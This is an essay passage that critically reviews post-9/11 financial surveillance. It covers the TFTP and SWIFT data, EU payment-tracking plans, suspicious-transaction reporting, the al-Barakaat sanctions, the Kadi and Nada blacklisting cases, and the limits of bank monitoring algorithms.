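The TFTP would not satisfy Amoore and de Goede even if it followed all its rules. In *Data Wars Beyond Surveillance*, Wesseling, de Goede and Amoore (2012) treat it as an example of a wider "data war", in which governments use data on the world's payments to manage an uncertain future. They set out to open the programme's "black box", a phrase they use in two senses. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie uses it for a device or procedure that people rely on without asking how it works inside. People involved in the programme also used it for the encrypted sets of data that the Treasury received from SWIFT.

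For them, opening the box also has two parts: reconstructing how officials handled the data and what software they used to analyse it, and raising the ethical and political questions that these procedures tend to hide. They want critics to go beyond "righting of the wrongs", such as stronger privacy protection, and ask what such practices "make of us and our world".

Better rules can in principle answer a privacy complaint that the Treasury took too much data, kept it too long or let the wrong person see it, but they can't answer an objection to storing millions of people's payment records in case one of them later matters. That objection applies to the shopkeeper's message even if no analyst ever opens it, because a government now holds the record of an ordinary purchase as possible evidence. *The Great (Data) Bank Robbery*, another study of the SWIFT affair, also questions the politics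 of mass access to commercial databanks.

It's hard to know what would settle whether storing the records is itself harmful. A defender could argue that banks already hold the same records, and that most people would accept the Treasury keeping a copy if it helped catch the people behind an attack. Critics would then have to point to a harm caused by the storage itself, such as people avoiding lawful payments for fear that they might look suspicious.

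The privacy reforms were also more important than this contrast can make them seem. At first, the Treasury kept the messages indefinitely, and SWIFT's own observers couldn't see the search results. By 2021, most of the data could be kept for only five years, and overseers had blocked 114 searches. These changes left the basic practice in place, but they matter to anyone whose payments an analyst would otherwise have read.

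### Europe's own tracking system

In her article *The SWIFT affair and the global politics of European security* (2012), de Goede questions whether the dispute was between American security and European privacy, as European politicians often presented it. The affair, she argues, allowed the EU to present itself to the world as a promoter of privacy and data protection. At the same time, the EU was developing its own system for tracking terrorist finance and eagerly adopting security measures based on risk and data. She concludes that the EU's own practices need critical attention too.

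The European system began partly as a privacy measure. EUobserver reported on a draft with three options that would let the EU stop sending bulk data to the United States, at a set-up cost of between €33 million and €47 million. In the parliamentary debate on the Europol inspection, the Maltese member Simon Busuttil called for "an EU TFTP" for much the same reason. De Goede's point still holds, because analysing the data in Europe would change who searched people's payments but would not end the searches.

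Later plans support her more strongly. The sixth review ended with an agreement to hold the next one at the beginning of 2024. The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), which announced a new counter-terrorism agenda on 26 February 2026, still describes the TFTP agreement as a source of "valuable leads" but gives no newer figures. The Commission also wants an EU-wide system by 2030 to cover what the TFTP leaves out: transfers within the EU and the Single European Payments Area, crypto-assets and online payments. Investigators could also use this system to trace the proceeds of organised crime, whereas the agreement with the United States limits the TFTP to terrorism and its financing.

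The Commission now says the system is meant to close gaps in tracking, whereas the earlier draft promised an end to bulk transfers. It planned a study in early 2026 of what the system would need. If the system retrieved records from banks only when investigators named a suspect, instead of copying payments in bulk, it would avoid the store of innocent people's payments that critics object to in the TFTP. Investigators could still follow a suspect's payments to people who had done nothing wrong.

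## What happens to people who are flagged, and whether they can object

The Treasury's analysts need a suspect before they can search SWIFT records. Banks and money-transfer companies often start without one, because the law requires them to check all their customers' payments and report any that may be linked to crime or terrorism. A report can lead to a prison sentence, a closed account or nothing, and the customer's chances of objecting depend largely on the outcome.

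### From a money transfer to a prison sentence

De Goede's *The chain of security* (2017) follows a single payment. On 29 May 2014, a 28-year-old Dutchman sent €326 through Western Union to middlemen in Turkey, who handed it to his brother, a known Islamic State fighter.

Western Union reported the transfer as "unusual", a term that Dutch law leaves companies to interpret. At the time, many companies were checking transfers and cash withdrawals in parts of Turkey for signs of people travelling to join Islamic State. Soldiers stationed there and families visiting relatives also use cash machines, so staff combined location with other information, such as loans, spending patterns and social networks.

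The report went to the Dutch financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national office that receives such reports. Companies reported 237,431 money transfers to it in 2014, of which some 14,000 (about 6%) had a possible link to terrorism. An FIU typically compares a report with its own databases, company registers, tax records and social media. In this case the Dutch unit declared the payment "suspicious", as it did with about 11% of unusual transactions that year. The police, tax authorities and fraud offices can then legally see the information. Police arrested the sender, and in March 2016 a Rotterdam court sentenced him to 24 months for financing terrorism. The evidence included the €326 transfer and eight others, totalling €17,000.

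De Goede borrows the idea of a chain from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who followed soil samples from the Amazon until they became facts in a scientific paper. The payment also takes on a new meaning at each step. Western Union only had to find it odd, and the FIU only had to think it worth passing on. Neither had to believe that the sender was guilty, and each could leave the real decision to someone further along the chain. De Goede concludes that judgement in such a system is dispersed.

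This is a good description of how a suspicion grows, but the case itself is reassuring. The last link was a court, which heard evidence and took responsibility for its verdict. Most reports never reach a court, as de Goede acknowledges. A bank can drop a customer it considers risky without a judge ever reviewing the reasons. That customer is less able to object than the man in Rotterdam, although nobody has accused her of a crime.

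FIUs also use the reports they receive to describe typical patterns of terrorist financing, and these descriptions influence what banks look for. If banks report many transfers to one region, FIUs may give that region more weight in their next description, whether or not the transfers financed terrorism.

### Remittances, charities and al-Barakaat

Much of the burden falls on people who send money abroad or give to Muslim charities. In *Speculative security*, De Goede (2012) examines measures against legal payments that officials think might support terrorism, such as migrants' remittances and zakat, the charitable giving that Islam requires. She argues that officials end up dividing charities into good and bad, which limits where people can give and what they feel able to say. In *Differentiating Hawala in Criminal Court*, Ercanbrack (2024) found that police officers and academics still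 often assume that hawala serves a criminal purpose, although its main users are labour migrants. Courts and police confiscate remittances, and hawala agents frequently face money-laundering charges.

The best-documented example is al-Barakaat, a company that Somalis abroad used to send money home when Somalia had no functioning banks. In 2001 it had more than 180 offices in 40 countries, and the United Nations used it to pay for relief work. It settled its accounts through ordinary bank transfers, so American banks could see the money leave, though people often call the company a hawala.

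According to the 9/11 Commission's *Al-Barakaat Case Study*, a Minneapolis bank began filing reports in 1996 about large cash deposits that were sent the next day to one account in the United Arab Emirates. The FBI opened a money-laundering case in 1997 but closed it in August 1998 because its agents could not find an underlying crime or tell what the transfers were for. The pattern was unusual for a bank customer but normal for a business that collected migrants' wages and sent them to a country without banks. By September 2001 there were hundreds of reports.

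Informants claimed that Osama bin Laden had helped finance the company and that it passed money to a Somali Islamist group. Much of this was hearsay, though one FBI agent trusted two sources who said they had dealt directly with senior managers. After the attacks, Treasury officials gave preliminary approval for sanctions based on a one-page memo. Several FBI field offices asked for another 60 to 90 days to investigate, but the White House and the Treasury's leaders wanted a major announcement every four weeks. Once the analysts had a case against the parent company, they could add its branches from a seized telephone list or a business directory, without needing evidence against each one.

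On 7 November 2001 federal agents raided eight offices. One belonged to Abdullahi Farah, a Somali-born American who sent about $200,000 a month in remittances from Minneapolis and earned about $1,200 a month from the business. The agents took his records and equipment and sealed the door. The government froze some $298,000 of his customers' money, about six weeks of remittances, and put his company on the American and UN lists of supporters of terrorism. Farah said he had never met the founder of the al-Barakaat network. Paul O'Neill, the Treasury Secretary, said that $25 million a year had gone from the network to terrorism. Treasury officials later told the 9/11 Commission's staff that the evidence for some of the early listings was quite weak.

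The UN removed the founder and the companies from its list in 2012, and the United States removed the founder in 2016, as the Somaliland Sun reported. In February 2020, after more than eighteen years of sanctions, the Treasury delisted 27 entities and two individuals, stating in its *Notice of OFAC Sanctions Actions* (2020) only that circumstances "no longer warrant" their inclusion. A Treasury spokeswoman said they had "long since stopped providing support" to al-Qaeda or other terrorist groups, but the department did not withdraw its accusation that they had once provided it.

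Al-Barakaat supports de Goede's argument about who is harmed by a weak suspicion, but it is less useful as evidence about data mining. The pattern in the bank records came before any accusation, but investigators closed the case when they had only the pattern. The freeze came from informants' claims and political haste. People treated the branches as guilty by association, quite literally, but they did so with a telephone list rather than an algorithm.

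The Commission's staff also looked at two Muslim charities in Illinois, and the Center for Effective Government quotes their conclusions. Officials' concerns were "not baseless", but the investigation found little compelling evidence that either charity had funded al-Qaeda, at least after the United States listed it as a terrorist organisation in 1999. Prosecutors didn't obtain a terrorism conviction in either case.

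These cases show how severe the harm can be, but not how common it is. The Treasury claimed that its action against al-Barakaat disrupted about $65 million a year in remittances from the United States. There is no similar figure for accounts that banks have closed by mistake. The Dutch FIU's 11% can't be used as one, because a customer whose transfer goes no further may suffer no harm. The best evidence that some groups suffer more comes from bank employees, who told researchers on one of de Goede's projects that financial data mining is discriminatory, as she reports in *Engagement all the way down* (2020). This is stronger support than she and Amoore had in 2005 for their claim about marginal groups, because it comes from people who run the systems, but their testimony doesn't count the people harmed.

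In a review of *Speculative Security*, Cristophers praises the case studies but questions de Goede's claim that the aim of pursuing terrorist money is to extend security measures over more of life. He asks whether governments are sometimes just trying to protect people. The al-Barakaat file gives his objection some support. The officials in it seem to have been hurrying to look serious about terrorism and showed little sign of planning to govern everyday life, though their motive made no difference to Farah's customers.

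### The Kadi case

In *Risk before Justice*, Amoore (2008) argues that law both authorises risk-based security and provides ways to contest it, so she rejects the description of such security as a suspension of law. In 2006, for instance, the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's agreement to give the United States airline passenger data, because the agreement had the wrong legal basis. The court didn't uphold the European Parliament's complaint about privacy. The United States later obtained similar information by making it a condition of visa-free travel.

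Amoore's main example is the Automated Targeting System, which American officials developed to score cargo and then applied to people. It calculates a traveller's risk from data such as financial records, past one-way trips and how the traveller bought the ticket. The government classifies the calculation and may keep the result for up to forty years. Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that people could never meaningfully see, challenge or correct their score. Even a traveller who could see her score would have trouble disproving it, because it concerns what she might do in future.

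Blacklists are a better test of what courts can do, because they name people. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with interests in Europe, was added to the American, UN and EU lists after the attacks and didn't know what he was supposed to have done. O'Neill later explained the attraction of freezing money without confiscating it: "the threshold of evidence could be lower and the net wider". Until 2008 the UN didn't formally notify the people it listed, and they might find out when their bank cards stopped working. The Transnational Institute's *Blacklisted* adds that the evidence is usually secret intelligence, which neither the people listed nor the courts reviewing a listing see.

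Kadi lost in a lower EU court in 2005 but won on appeal in 2008, when the European Court of Justice found that his rights of defence "were patently not respected". The EU then sent him a summary of the reasons for his listing. It listed him again almost immediately, van Ginkel notes in *Kadi-Judgement Revisited* (2011). He sued again and won in 2010, and the European Court of Justice decided the appeal in July 2013. De Wet, in *From Kadi to Nada*, reads that decision as putting human rights standards ahead of the Security Council's sanctions.

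These victories show that courts can review preemptive measures, so preemption does not escape law in that sense. But De Goede argues in *Blacklisting and the ban* that the courts also made blacklisting more respectable. In 2008 the judges accepted that freezing a suspect's money was not disproportionate in itself and that it had to be done without warning. They objected to the lack of reasons and review. Legal challenges can therefore help write preemption into law. De Goede expects disputes about time limits and standards of evidence to produce permanent rules for what began as an emergency measure, with a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial.

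De Goede is right that a procedural victory can leave the underlying power intact, as Kadi's quick relisting showed. But her argument is hard to test, because it treats Kadi's victory as preemption entering the law and could have treated his defeat as preemption escaping it. The amount of evidence judges demand is a better measure. If a government has to produce solid evidence that a man supports terrorism, it is no longer acting on a mere possibility, and preemption in Amoore and de Goede's sense has shrunk even though freezing assets remains legal. De Goede saw this possibility herself, noting that in the 2010 judgment the court called the freeze punitive as well as preventive and questioned whether it was really temporary. The 2013 decision came two years after her article and, on de Wet's reading, makes her pessimism look somewhat overdone.

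A legal victory can also come too late. The UN travel ban stopped Youssef Nada, an Egyptian-born banker, from leaving the tiny Italian enclave inside Switzerland where he lived, even for hospital treatment on a broken hand. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation in 2005 for lack of evidence, but he stayed on the list for years. The European Court of Human Rights eventually reached a result similar to that in Kadi's case.

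Both men had a listing they could challenge. Kadi's victories do very little for a customer whose bank drops her because of a risk profile, since she has no such document, or for a traveller who may never learn that an officer stopped her because of a score.

### The mobile norm

In their 2021 essay, Amoore and de Goede argue that it has become even harder to object. They write that association rules guided security decisions for the first decade after 9/11, and that neural networks then began to generate rules themselves. A neural network is a program that adjusts a very large number of internal values until its output fits the examples it is given. Nobody can read those values the way they could read a rule such as "if the fare was cash and the ticket one-way".

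The contrast is slightly overstated, because the 1993 shopping algorithm also found its rules in the data. The real difference is that an analyst can read the resulting association rules.

Amoore and de Goede call the resulting standard a "mobile norm", one "that is both flexible and unknowable". People cannot adjust their behaviour to it as drivers can to a speed limit. Suppose a bank's system flags behaviour that differs from that of its other customers. A shopkeeper who has always banked her takings in cash may be flagged when the shops around her switch to cards, although she has changed nothing. If she suspects discrimination, she has no fixed rule to point to. Amoore and de Goede ask how anyone can intervene in an algorithm that keeps changing what counts as suspicious.

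Recent research on banks describes much simpler technology. Amicelle (2025), in *Financial crime and surveillance*, finds that the monitoring programmes mostly use "quite basic if-then commands". Algorithms still make an important difference because they can check everybody's payments all the time, whereas banks' closer manual reviews cover only the riskiest 1% or so of customers. But the software only produces alerts, and an analyst investigates each one before deciding what to do. De Goede had made a similar point in *The chain of security*, contrasting this practice with "the more sensational claims in the literature".

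Bosma (2022), in *Banks as security actors*, gives a more mixed picture. She spent three months observing a major Dutch bank and interviewed people in the Netherlands and Britain. She describes fixed rules and two kinds of machine learning. Supervised models learn from cases people have already labelled, while unsupervised models look for structure or outliers in unlabelled data. The shopkeeper's problem is most likely to arise with an unsupervised model. Supervised models have the difficulty Friedman raised in 2002, since banks have very few confirmed terrorists to learn from.

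Amicelle's judgement draws partly on his own research from 2022, and banks may well have adopted more complex models since. On the published evidence, though, *Datawars* describes where banks are heading better than it describes what an ordinary bank does now. The difference between simple rules and neural networks matters to anyone who wants to object. Customers can't know a simple rule mainly because the bank keeps it secret, partly for the good reason that criminals would use it to avoid detection. A judge or regulator could still demand to see the rule and ask the analyst why she acted on an alert. With a neural network, access to the model may not produce an explanation that a customer could dispute. Amoore was already using the idea of a mobile norm in 2008, before neural networks became common in security, and secrecy was a large part of why people could not know the norms in her examples.

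### Does financial monitoring find terrorists?

In February 2017 the Dutch parliament held a roundtable on terrorist financing, with speakers from the banks, the financial intelligence unit, the central bank and the secret service. De Goede spoke as a critic and was surprised to find her views close to those of the Dutch Banking Association, which was also sceptical about profiling transactions for terrorism and thought the existing rules ineffective. The next day the association asked to interview her for its online magazine. She agreed, but later wondered whether the banks wanted her expertise or just her support against expensive regulation.

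The banks' interest is a reason to treat their claims with caution, but they also know better than anyone what their systems find. One banker told de Goede's project that the regulator was asking for the impossible, and that reporting every customer who owned a car and had some link to Turkey would produce "99% false positives". The figure was part of a complaint about an absurdly broad profile, not a measured error rate. Bosma, who watched the work, also concludes that the system is ineffective and inefficient, because it is extremely difficult to recognise an intention to finance terrorism in a pattern of payments.

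The sums help explain why. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph*, the 1998 embassy bombings cost about $10,000. Roughly $300,000 for the 9/11 attacks passed through American bank accounts over nearly two years. Divided evenly among the nineteen hijackers, that is about $650 a month each, which would hardly stand out from ordinary spending on rent and groceries.

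Yet the 9/11 Commission's staff also called following the money "a particularly powerful tool" for identifying terrorists and their sympathisers. Officials give plausible examples, such as a new bank account in another city, which can show that a suspect has moved. The Dutch FIU presented its own success story, the €326 transfer, to parliament in the same month as the roundtable. De Goede's account doesn't establish whether Western Union's report led the police to the sender or they were already watching the brother's family. Either way, the transfer helped to convict a man of sending money to a terrorist.

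The most striking official example is a case Michael Chertoff described to the European Parliament. In June 2003, an inspector in Chicago used passenger data and other analysis to pick out a man for questioning. Officers weren't satisfied with his answers, took his fingerprints and refused him entry. Investigators later found those prints on the steering wheel of a vehicle bomb that had killed 132 people in Iraq. Amoore discusses the story as a carefully staged presentation of evidence. Chertoff certainly selected the example, and the officers relied on questioning as well as data. But the staging doesn't make the story false, and a critic of preemption has to accept that flagging people this way may sometimes stop a killer.

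The sceptics and the officials disagree less than they appear to. The bankers doubt that a profile can pick an unknown terrorist out of millions of customers, and the officials' strongest examples in finance concern the payments and contacts of people already under suspicion. Some banks and police forces have moved towards this narrower approach, and Bosma describes partnerships in Britain and the Netherlands in which the police share information about particular cases with banks, outside any official criminal investigation. This will probably find more terrorists than searching for customers who fit a profile, such as having Turkish relatives and a car. But a bank may also start examining a customer because the police have mentioned her name, without the public listing that allowed Kadi to go to court.
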